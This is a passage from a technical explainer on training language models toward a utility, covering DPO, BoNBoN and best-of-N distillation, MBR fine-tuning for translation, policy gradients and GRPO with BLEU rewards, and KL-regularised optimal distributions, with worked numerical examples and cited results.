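−log σ(β log [p(y_w | x) / p₀(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p₀(y_l | x)])

Here p₀ is the reference model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how close the trained model stays to p₀. The formula comes from a standard model of human choice, in which the probability that someone prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. DPO uses β times the log-ratio as the reward, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training. The utility only has to rank the two outputs, so it doesn't need to be differentiable.

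The loss depends on how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other, so training can reduce it while making the better output less likely. Suppose C is the better output, A is the worse one, and β is 1. If training raises C from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers A from 0.6 to 0.3, the loss is about 0.15. If it instead lowers C from 0.1 to 0.06 and A from 0.6 to 0.06, the loss is the same. The probability that C and A lose goes to other outputs, which in a real model can be ones that nobody has ranked. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reports that with a closely related loss, it tended to go to very long responses.

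Their own method, BoNBoN, samples N responses to each prompt and trains on the best and the worst. One part of the loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the best response, which stops its probability from falling. The other part sets a target for how much the log-ratio between the best and worst responses should grow. Gui and colleagues derived this target from the best-of-N distribution:

(N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

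For N = 8, the target is about 18.

### How much of the gain survives

Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best-of-8 sampling on a dialogue dataset. With a single response, the trained model won about 85% of comparisons with the original model. A best-of-N winner beats a fresh sample from the same model with probability N / (N + 1), so best-of-8 itself would win 89%, while an unchanged model would win 50%. Training therefore kept about nine tenths of best-of-8's gain. DPO could reach a similar win rate, but only with responses nearly twice as long. Fine-tuning on winners alone improved the model only marginally.

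In that experiment, the same reward model chose the training examples and judged the results, which may make the trained model look better than it is. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2025) used a separate, larger reward model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Best-of-100 beat all the trained models at every sampling temperature. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to minimise the reverse divergence, came closest. BoNBoN was competitive only at low temperatures.

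Finkelstein and colleagues did the equivalent for MBR decoding. They took 200,000 English sentences from the web, generated 256 German translations of each, and used MBR decoding with the metric BLEURT to pick one. They then fine-tuned the same 375-million-parameter model on its selected translations and went back to decoding with beam search. Higher scores are better on all three metrics in the table.

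| Metric | Original model, beam search | Original model, MBR decoding | Fine-tuned model, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 76.78 | 81.09 | 77.79 |
| COMET | 57.79 | 59.35 | 59.94 |
| MetricX-23 | −0.73 | −0.67 | −0.69 |

On BLEURT, the fine-tuned model kept only 23% of MBR decoding's 4.31-point gain. But part of that gain may come from peculiarities of the metric, because MBR decoding had maximised BLEURT directly. On MetricX-23, the fine-tuned model kept about two thirds of the gain, and on COMET it did better than MBR decoding, the method it had learned from. COMET is not a fully independent check, because it and BLEURT were trained on the same human ratings.

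The selection was essential, since COMET fell by 0.71 points when Finkelstein and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own beam search translations of a smaller set of sentences. They also tried selecting translations with a metric that needs no reference, which was 109 times as fast as MBR scoring. Professional translators compared several of the systems using an error score, where lower is better. Beam search with the original model scored 1.42, and reranking its outputs scored 1.29. Fine-tuning on human translations lowered the score to 1.18, and further training on the model's own reranked outputs lowered it to 1.10.

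A second round of fine-tuning on the same 30,000 sentences lowered COMET from 59.63 to 58.06, whereas reward rose steadily with BOND. Applying the same metric again at decoding time also lowered COMET. After fine-tuning on MBR outputs for the smaller set, beam search scored 58.02 and MBR decoding with BLEURT scored 55.21, but reranking with a different metric scored 60.03.

Developers who plan to keep using best-of-N after training may get better results by training the model for it. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on mathematics problems with Google's Gemma 2B. Fine-tuning on the best of 16 samples improved the model's best-of-N accuracy, but reinforcement learning that rewarded the best-of-N result improved it more.

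### What the examples leave out

A model can learn a behaviour from examples only if the examples contain it. This is a particular problem for self-generated data because, as *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang et al., 2024) points out, good samples are hard to obtain on difficult tasks. If all the samples miss a rare correct answer such as "Joe", a loop that always keeps the best output trains the model on a wrong answer. Fine-tuning has an advantage over best-of-N here because a person or a stronger model can supply the missing answer.

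Finkelstein and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on MBR translations from a stronger teacher, PaLM 2. The small model then scored 63.51 on COMET, almost matching the 63.76 that PaLM 2 itself achieved with MBR decoding. It also scored higher than when it was fine-tuned directly on human translations, although PaLM 2 had first been trained on those translations.

The model must also be able to learn what the examples show. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues compared fine-tuning with best-of-N mathematically, using a simple case of generating strings of zeros and ones. Fine-tuning handles long outputs better if the learner can represent the correct rule, but otherwise this advantage is no longer guaranteed.

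Examples written by others also contain no information about the model's own errors. Suppose the only example is translation C, and the model gives it a probability of 0.4. The loss is 0.92 whether the other 0.6 goes to A, which drops a clause, or to B, which is only clumsy. But the expected utility is 0.44 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. Scoring samples from the model would reveal the difference. Teacher forcing adds to the problem because it never trains the model to continue after its own mistakes.

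Experiments have given conflicting results on how much it helps to train a model on its own outputs. Gui and colleagues got much better results by training on the model's own best and worst responses than on the response pairs that came with their datasets. Finkelstein and colleagues got better results by training on PaLM 2's translations than on the model's own, and concluded that the quality of the examples was the main reason their method worked. A strong enough teacher can apparently make up for the lack of feedback on the model's own errors.

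Finally, the examples reflect the utility the developer had in mind when choosing them. If users' preferences change, best-of-N needs only a new reward model, whereas a fine-tuned model needs retraining, according to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025). A developer who has kept the old samples can save some work by scoring them again. But if the old model rarely produced what users now want, the developer also needs new examples.

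## How can BLEU, which has no gradient, be a training objective?

Reinforcement learning can train a model to score well on BLEU, even though no gradient can pass through BLEU. The model produces outputs during training, the metric scores them, and the scores determine how the optimiser changes the weights. Fine-tuning on utility-aligned data, by contrast, uses a metric only to choose examples.

### BLEU's formula

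Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU in 2002 as a quick substitute for human evaluation of translations. It counts the n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that an output shares with a reference. For one output and one reference, the usual version is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference, and BP is a brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has m, BP is 1 when c is at least m and e^(1 − m/c) when c is smaller. An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, which stops a system from scoring well by repeating a common word.

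Suppose the reference is "the minister signed the treaty in Geneva".

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister signed the treaty at Geneva | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| the minister signed the treaty | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| the minister signed a treaty in Geneva | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving out the place lowers the score less than getting a preposition wrong, and changing one article reduces the score to zero because no four-word sequence matches. Zeros like this are rare in normal use, because BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set before it computes the score. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output, so developers usually modify the formula. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) starts every n-gram count at 1 instead of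 0. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) uses a related score called GLEU, which pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the smaller of two fractions, the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference and the share of the reference's n-grams that match the output. GLEU gives the three outputs above 0.68, 0.64 and 0.55.

### Why BLEU has no gradient

Gradient-based training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the objective. This effect can be computed for cross-entropy because a small change in a weight slightly changes the token probabilities, and therefore the loss. BLEU depends only on the output words, which such a small change usually leaves the same.

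Suppose a model has written "the minister signed the treaty" and gives "in" a probability of 0.52 as the next word and "at" 0.48. Greedy decoding picks "in", and the finished sentence has a BLEU score of 1. If a change in the weights shifts the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49, the output and its score stay the same. Once "at" becomes more likely than "in", the score jumps from 1 to 0.64. The derivative of BLEU with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no direction for updating the weights.

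### The policy gradient

The average BLEU score of a model's samples does change smoothly with the weights, because the weights determine how often each output appears. For an input x, this average is the expected reward

J = Σ_y p(y | x) × r(y)

where r(y) is the reward, such as the BLEU score of y against the reference. Each output has a fixed reward, so only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient is

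∇J = Σ_y r(y) × ∇p(y | x)

This sum runs over every possible output, far too many to compute. But ∇p equals p × ∇log p, so

∇J = Σ_y p(y | x) × r(y) × ∇log p(y | x)

The gradient of the expected score is the average of r(y) × ∇log p(y | x) over the model's own samples. A developer can estimate this average by sampling an output, scoring it, and multiplying the gradient of the output's log-probability by the score. As in fine-tuning on utility-aligned data, the score needs no gradient. Reinforcement learning researchers call the rule that chooses actions a policy, so this is a policy gradient. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

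The formula closely resembles the weighted fine-tuning objective of Singh and colleagues, which multiplies log p(y | x) by a reward. Unlike that objective, a policy gradient requires samples from the current model, so training has to keep generating new ones as the weights change.

In the running example, suppose the metric's scores match the utilities, and the model stores one adjustable log-score for each translation and converts the three into probabilities. The gradient on each log-score then works out as

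p(y | x) × (r(y) − J)

The expected reward J is 0.35. The last column shows the probabilities after one step, adding the gradients to the log-scores.

| Translation | Probability | Reward − 0.35 | Gradient | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.09 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.108 |

Expected utility rises from 0.35 to about 0.362. C exceeds the average by three times as much as B does, but the model samples it a third as often, so both get the same push. If C had a probability of 0.001, with A still at 0.6 and B at 0.399, the push on C would be about 0.0005, and a short training run might never sample it.

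### Baselines

A real training run estimates the gradient from one or a few samples. If it samples A, which has a reward of 0.2, the update raises A's log-score, with a gradient of 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08, even though A is the worst translation. Over many samples, the larger rewards for B and C outweigh such updates, but each step is very noisy.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward:

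(r(y) − b) × ∇log p(y | x)

Subtracting the baseline b leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled output, because the probabilities always sum to one and ∇log p therefore averages to zero over the model's samples. With b at 0.35, sampling A gives a gradient of −0.06 and lowers A's log-score. The true gradient for A is −0.09, and the baseline reduces the standard deviation of single-sample estimates from about 0.21 to 0.06.

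Researchers have obtained baselines in several ways. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a small regression model to predict the reward from the network's internal state. Google's system averaged the scores of 15 samples for each sentence. Self-critical training, described in the survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), uses the score of the greedy output, so an update makes a sample more likely only if it scores higher than that output. In the running example, the greedy output is A, so b is 0.2. Sampling A then changes nothing, while samples of B and C are weighted by 0.3 and 0.6.

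Even with a baseline, each output gets one score, and the update applies it equally to every token, including a wrong preposition in an otherwise good sentence. Reward shaping instead credits each token with the change in BLEU that it causes plus the changes from later tokens. Wu and colleagues found that this made almost no difference. On English-to-German translation, their system scored 27.23 with reward shaping and 27.22 without it.

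### Minimum risk training and GRPO

Minimum risk training samples a set S of outputs for each input and treats the set as if it contained every possible output. It gives each one the probability

Q(y) = p(y | x)^α / Σ_{y′ ∈ S} p(y′ | x)^α

and maximises the average reward under Q. The resulting gradient is

α × Σ_{y ∈ S} Q(y) × (r(y) − r̄) × ∇log p(y | x)

where r̄ is the average reward under Q and acts as a built-in baseline. Setting α below 1 gives rare outputs more weight. If S contains A, B and C once each and α is 0.5, Q is about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the gradients on the log-scores are about −0.051, 0.014 and 0.037. C now gets more than twice as large a push as B. It still has to be among the samples, however.

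*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) proves with a small counterexample that minimum risk training does not quite maximise the expected reward. The counterexample has three possible outputs and one adjustable parameter. The expected reward is highest when the parameter is 0.25, but minimum risk training with two samples at a time settles at about 0.295. The method has still worked well in translation experiments, often better than the plain policy gradient.

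Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a more recent method that also compares samples for the same input. It samples a group of K outputs and computes an advantage for each:

advantage of yₖ = (r(yₖ) − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage replaces the reward in the policy gradient. If a group of four samples contains A twice, B once and C once, the mean reward is 0.425 and the advantages are about −0.90 for each A, 0.30 for B and 1.51 for C. If all four samples are the same translation, which happens about 14% of the time in the running example, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

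Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the updates independent of the metric's scale. This is useful for BLEU because long, open-ended responses often have low scores that are close together, but it can also magnify differences that mean very little.

### Differentiable substitutes

Another approach replaces BLEU with a similar function that has a gradient. In *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score*, Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov (2017) use the model's word probabilities instead of the words to derive a formula that is never higher than the expected number of matches.

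Suppose the reference contains "treaty" once, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.7 at one position in the output and 0.2 at another. If the model samples the two positions independently, the expected number of matches is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, because a second "treaty" earns nothing. The lower bound is

0.7 / (1 + 0.2) + 0.2 / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.70

A small change in either probability changes this number slightly, so ordinary training can increase it without sampling outputs to score. For longer n-grams, the formula multiplies the probabilities of consecutive words. The derivation assumes that no word occurs twice in the reference, which is false for "the minister signed the treaty in Geneva" because "the" is repeated. The bound is also loose for full BLEU, which combines four n-gram lengths.

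Zhukov and colleagues first trained German-to-English models with cross-entropy, then continued with different objectives. On a small dataset with greedy decoding, further cross-entropy training scored 26.60 BLEU, REINFORCE 27.16, and the lower bound 27.83. With five beams, the scores were closer together, at 27.56, 27.85 and 28.10. On a much larger dataset, the lower bound improved greedy decoding from 17.12 to 18.65, but with five beams it scored 19.03, slightly below cross-entropy training at 19.23. On that dataset, beam search apparently provided the gains that the new objective had brought to greedy decoding.

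Making the training procedure differentiable does not help much if the objective stays the same. Ranzato and colleagues tried feeding a weighted mixture of the most likely words back into the model instead of a single word, which let gradients flow through the whole output. They kept the cross-entropy loss, and the method scored 17.77 on translation, compared with 17.74 for ordinary training. A policy gradient is more flexible than either this method or a differentiable substitute for BLEU because it works with any score. A substitute has to be derived separately for each metric.

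### Translation systems from 2015 to 2018

When Ranzato and colleagues applied REINFORCE to text generation in 2015, they could not get it to converge in a reasonable time from a randomly initialised model. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words or more, random sentences almost never receive a useful reward. Their solution, MIXER, starts from a model already trained with cross-entropy. It applies the policy gradient to the last two or three words of each sentence and cross-entropy to the earlier words, then gradually extends the policy gradient back to the beginning.

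For German-to-English translation with greedy decoding, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73. Another method in the same experiment kept the ordinary loss but replaced some of the reference words in the model's input with the model's own predictions, and it reached 20.12. Much of MIXER's gain on translation may therefore have come from training the model to continue from its own words, which teacher forcing never does, rather than from training on BLEU.

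The choice of metric mattered more when the models wrote news headlines. Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE-2, which measures the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the output. MIXER raised it from 13.01 to 16.22, while feeding the model its own predictions lowered it to 12.18. But improving one overlap metric can worsen another. The headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for ordinary training and 9.32 for a model trained on BLEU.

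In 2016, Google tested the approach on a much stronger system. It first trained translation models with cross-entropy, then continued training with GLEU as the reward while keeping a small amount of the cross-entropy objective. For English to French, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. For English to German, it rose by about 0.4 points on the development data but fell slightly on the test set, from 24.67 to 24.60.

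Google also had human raters compare translations on a scale from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of eight combined English-to-French models from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* gives three possible reasons: the raters saw only 500 sentences, the BLEU gain was small, or BLEU did not match people's judgments of quality. Because of these doubts, Google left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on production data.

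Changes to decoding could produce some of the same BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. On the English-to-French development set, ordinary beam search scored 30.3 before reinforcement learning and 32.0 after it. Adding a length correction and a penalty for leaving parts of the source untranslated raised these scores to 31.4 and 32.2. The two decoding rules reduced the benefit of reinforcement learning from 1.7 points to 0.8, probably because training on GLEU had already taught the model not to leave things out.

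Human ratings did improve in some other experiments. In *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017), reinforcement learning on an overlap metric beat ordinary training both on the metric and in human ratings. (This metric is also called GLEU, but unlike Google's, it takes the uncorrected source sentence into account.) For summarisation, *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* reports that a ROUGE reward raised ROUGE scores but made the summaries hard to read, and that adding cross-entropy back into the objective made them more readable. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), human raters found that training on BLEURT, a learned metric, reduced omissions, even though BLEU often fell.

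By 2018, translation models had become much stronger, and the gains from BLEU rewards were small. Wu and colleagues raised BLEU from 27.02 to 27.23 for English to German, from 34.12 to 34.47 for English to Chinese, and from 24.29 to 24.72 for Chinese to English.

### Did the rewards cause the gains?

Choshen and colleagues argued in 2019 that even these BLEU gains might have little to do with the reward. A trained translation model usually concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so training samples and reinforces those tokens. A better token with low probability may never appear in a sample. On this account, reinforcement learning mainly gives more probability to tokens that were already likely.

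A simulation tested how quickly REINFORCE could promote a better token, using 30,715 possible tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The correct token received a reward of 2, the other tokens among the ten most likely received 1, and the rest received 0. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. Tokens that started below fourth place gained almost no probability even after a million steps. In the real model, when the correct token was not ranked first, it was fourth or lower about half the time.

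They then trained a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward contains no information, but it can still sharpen a distribution. Without a baseline, every update raises the probability of whatever the model has just sampled. In the running example, the model samples A 60% of the time, and raising A's probability makes it more likely to be sampled again. The expected update is zero, but individual updates do not cancel out exactly, and Choshen and colleagues found that a single update was much more likely to raise the top token's probability than to lower it. In their experiment with BLEU rewards, the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Subtracting a baseline prevented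 the model from learning at all, which also made them suspect that something other than the reward was responsible.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison under a wider range of conditions. They used reinforcement learning to train models on translated TED talks, starting from either a model already trained on those talks or one trained on a different dataset. The table gives BLEU scores for beam search with five beams.

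| Further training on the talks | Model already trained on them | Model from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward with a baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | – | 29.38 |

With the model from another domain, a constant reward sharpened the distribution more than BLEU rewards did but brought no improvement. Lowering the learning rate yielded an average gain of only 0.09 points. The content of the reward clearly mattered here, and a baseline helped instead of preventing learning. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling at a higher temperature moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. This supports the idea that varied samples are important, as does Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that training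 on random samples worked better than training on beam search outputs.

Both papers found gains of only about half a point when the model had already learned from the same kind of data. In Choshen and colleagues' experiment, a sharper distribution could explain so small a gain, but it could not explain the 6.7-point gain from minimum risk training in a new domain. The simulation by Choshen and colleagues still shows a real limit, because a policy gradient can reinforce only what the model samples.

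Another argument against BLEU rewards is that computing BLEU requires a reference for every training sentence, and a developer who has those references can fine-tune on them directly. In this experiment, fine-tuning on the references worked better than any form of reinforcement learning, as the last row of the table shows. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU to stand in for human ratings of translations that have no reference, which is where they expected reinforcement learning to be most useful.

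### BLEU as a reward for chatbots

A chatbot can answer most requests in many different ways, so comparing its words with a reference seems even less suitable than in translation. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, nevertheless found that BLEU agreed with people's preferences surprisingly often. They took about 900 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models, and had other language models write references. With five references, the response with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had preferred 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer response was right 65.1% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 76.7% of the time. (For a larger reward model, the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6%.)

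A BLEU score can reflect more than wording because correct facts and requested formats also produce matching n-grams. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better response had the same figure (6.1 billion) and language headings as the reference, which raised its BLEU score.

Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and used responses from an existing dataset as references. People wrote 45.2% of these references and language models wrote the rest. The team selected the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores and trained for one pass over them with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt. They compared this with fine-tuning on the same references and with GRPO using the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, judged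 by another language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

On the larger Qwen model, training with BLEU produced most of the improvement that training with the reward model did. The random reward, which plays a similar role to Choshen and colleagues' constant reward, gained only a point on the larger model and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement with BLEU depended on what BLEU measured. Llama had little prior training on instructions, so Chang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on all 50,000 examples and measured the score of 29.1 after that step.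 Training with BLEU then did slightly better than training with the reward model, but worse than one pass of fine-tuning.

How BLEU rewards compare with fine-tuning depends heavily on how long the fine-tuning runs. With as many training steps as GRPO, fine-tuning beat the BLEU reward by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller one, and the two scored almost the same on Llama. The paper cautions that matching the number of steps does not make the methods fully comparable, because they learn so differently. Even so, these results give developers with good references little reason to prefer BLEU rewards based on benchmark scores alone.

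With the larger Qwen model, responses averaged 947 tokens after fine-tuning, 686 after BLEU training and 554 after training with the reward model. When Chang and colleagues checked factual claims against web search results, the BLEU-trained model did better than both alternatives on two of three datasets and about as well as the reward-model version on the third. Two human judges compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU and reward-model versions. One rated the BLEU response better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Both judges were co-authors of the paper, but they did not know which model had written each response.

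The method depends on the quality and style of the references. When Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 hard prompts, it averaged 45.3 with the original references, 42.4 with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only 34.6 with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost no better than the starting model. Gemini's responses were much longer than the others, averaging 670 tokens, while the training setup limited the model's own responses to 512. A model trained on these references would often have incurred BLEU's brevity penalty however well it answered, which may partly explain the low score.

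The choice of prompts also mattered. With the original references, 1,000 randomly chosen prompts gave an average of 40.7. The 1,000 prompts on which the starting model already had the highest BLEU scores gave 33.4, below the starting model's average.

BLEU agreed poorly with human preferences on mathematics and reasoning. Equivalent expressions can share few n-grams, and a wrong result may differ from the right one by a single digit. When Chang and colleagues required the model to write out its reasoning before answering the general prompts, and applied BLEU only to the final answer, the average fell from 45.3 to 38.6.

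BLEU is very fast to compute. The fastest version tested took about a fiftieth as long as an 8-billion-parameter reward model. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) reports a version for graphics processors that scores 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens each in 19 milliseconds, compared with 764 milliseconds for a standard program on an ordinary processor.

### Overlap metrics alongside learned rewards

A recent translation system from Google combines an overlap metric with several learned ones. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which Google first fine-tuned on human and machine translations and then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward combined five scores:

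- MetricX, a neural metric that predicts translation quality from the source and the output
- AutoMQM, a language model trained to mark translation errors
- ChrF, an overlap metric that counts matching sequences of characters
- a language model that marks phrases a native speaker would not use
- a general reward model for abilities such as reasoning and following instructions

ChrF is the only one of these that uses references. It matches characters instead of whole words, so a word with the right stem but the wrong ending gets partial credit. Google created the references with best-of-N. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 128 translations of each source text, and a version of MetricX picked the best. ChrF then rewarded the new model for producing similar translations.

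AutoMQM and the check for unnatural phrases mark specific parts of a translation, so their scores can apply to individual tokens. The training method adds these scores to the rewards for the whole output, which gives the model more precise feedback than a single BLEU score could.

The largest model's average MetricX error across 55 language pairs fell from 4.04 to 3.09. MetricX was one of the rewards, but COMET, which was not, also improved, from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter model with the original on ten language pairs. They found that the new model made fewer or less serious errors on seven pairs, did about the same on the two pairs with German as the target language, and did worse on Japanese to English, mainly because it mistranslated more names. These comparisons measure the combined effect of fine-tuning and all five rewards, so ChrF's own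 contribution is unknown.

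## Do reward training and reward-guided decoding aim at the same distribution?

When a model is trained on a reward alone, the optimal solution is to give all the probability to the highest-scoring output. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". Developers usually prevent it by adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, the optimal distribution has a simple formula, and several decoding methods aim at that same distribution without changing the weights.

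### Reward minus a KL penalty

KL divergence measures how far a new distribution q has moved from the reference model p₀:

KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ_y q(y | x) × log [q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. In the running example, a system that always returns translation C has a KL divergence of log(1 / 0.1), or about 2.30, from the original model. (All logarithms here are natural.)

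Training then maximises

expected reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

where β is the penalty strength. In their survey, Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty stabilises training and discourages the model from exploiting weaknesses in an imperfect reward model. A small divergence also suggests that the model has kept most of its other abilities.

With β at 0.2, the unchanged model scores 0.35 on this objective. Always returning C scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 2.30, or about 0.34, which is slightly less. The distribution that maximizes the objective lies between the two.

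### The reweighted optimum

The distribution that maximises the objective is

q*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p₀ × exp(r / β) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

To see why, solve the formula for the reward:

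r(x, y) = β log [q*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the only optimum. Any other distribution has a lower objective value, by β times its KL divergence from q*.

With β at 0.2, the factors for A, B and C are e^1, e^2.5 and e^4, or about 2.7, 12.2 and 54.6. Multiplying them by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 1.63, 3.65 and 5.46, and dividing each product by their sum gives the probabilities in the third row of the table.

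| Penalty strength β | A | B | C | Expected utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.30 |

DPO has the same optimum. The log-ratio reward in its loss is the rearranged formula above without β log Z(x), which cancels because it is the same for both outputs in a pair.

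### Reaching the optimum by training or by decoding

Korbak and Perez separate the choice of a target distribution from the method for approximating it. They describe the target, q*, as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. No one can compute q* directly for a real model because Z(x) sums over every possible output.

Reinforcement learning trains the model's weights so that its output distribution approximates q*. It subtracts β log(q / p₀) from each sampled output's reward before applying the policy gradient.

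Decoding leaves p₀ unchanged and approximates q* separately for each query. The most direct method, rejection sampling, draws an output, accepts it with probability exp((r − highest possible r) / β), and otherwise tries again. The accepted outputs follow q* exactly. In the running example with β at 0.2, it accepts A 5% of the time, B 22% of the time and C always, so each accepted output takes about five draws on average. But the number of draws can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the worst case is e²⁰, or about 485 million draws.

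*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to produce a sequence of outputs whose distribution approaches q*. More computation brings that distribution closer to q* for a given prompt, whereas a trained model's approximation is fixed for all prompts.

### How far best-of-N moves the model

Best-of-N has no penalty term, but the number of samples limits how far it can move from the reference model:

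KL(best-of-N ‖ p₀) ≤ log N − (N − 1) / N

The formula assumes an idealised case in which no two samples have the same score. Let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its density is N × u^(N − 1), and the average of the logarithm of that density is log N − (N − 1) / N.

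*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Many researchers had used it as the exact value. It is accurate when the model has so many possible outputs that a batch rarely contains the same one twice. With only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at around 20 samples. Published comparisons that rely on it therefore overstate how far best-of-N moves from the reference model.

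In the running example, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.52, below the bound of 0.64. The reweighted optimum with the same divergence has probabilities of about 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45. Its expected utility is 0.578, compared with 0.564 for best-of-4. Best-of-4 achieves about 94% of the gain possible at that divergence, even though it returns B 53% of the time and the optimum returns B 36% of the time. In a three-output example from Beirami and colleagues, the distributions also differed clearly, but their trade-offs between win rate and divergence were almost the same.

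They also compared best-of-N with sampling until an output passes a fixed threshold, which gives better outputs for the same average number of samples. If a quarter of outputs pass, this takes four samples on average, and the result beats a fresh sample 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But its divergence is 1.39, more than twice the bound for best-of-4, and at equal divergence best-of-N gives better outputs.

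### When best-of-N matches the optimum

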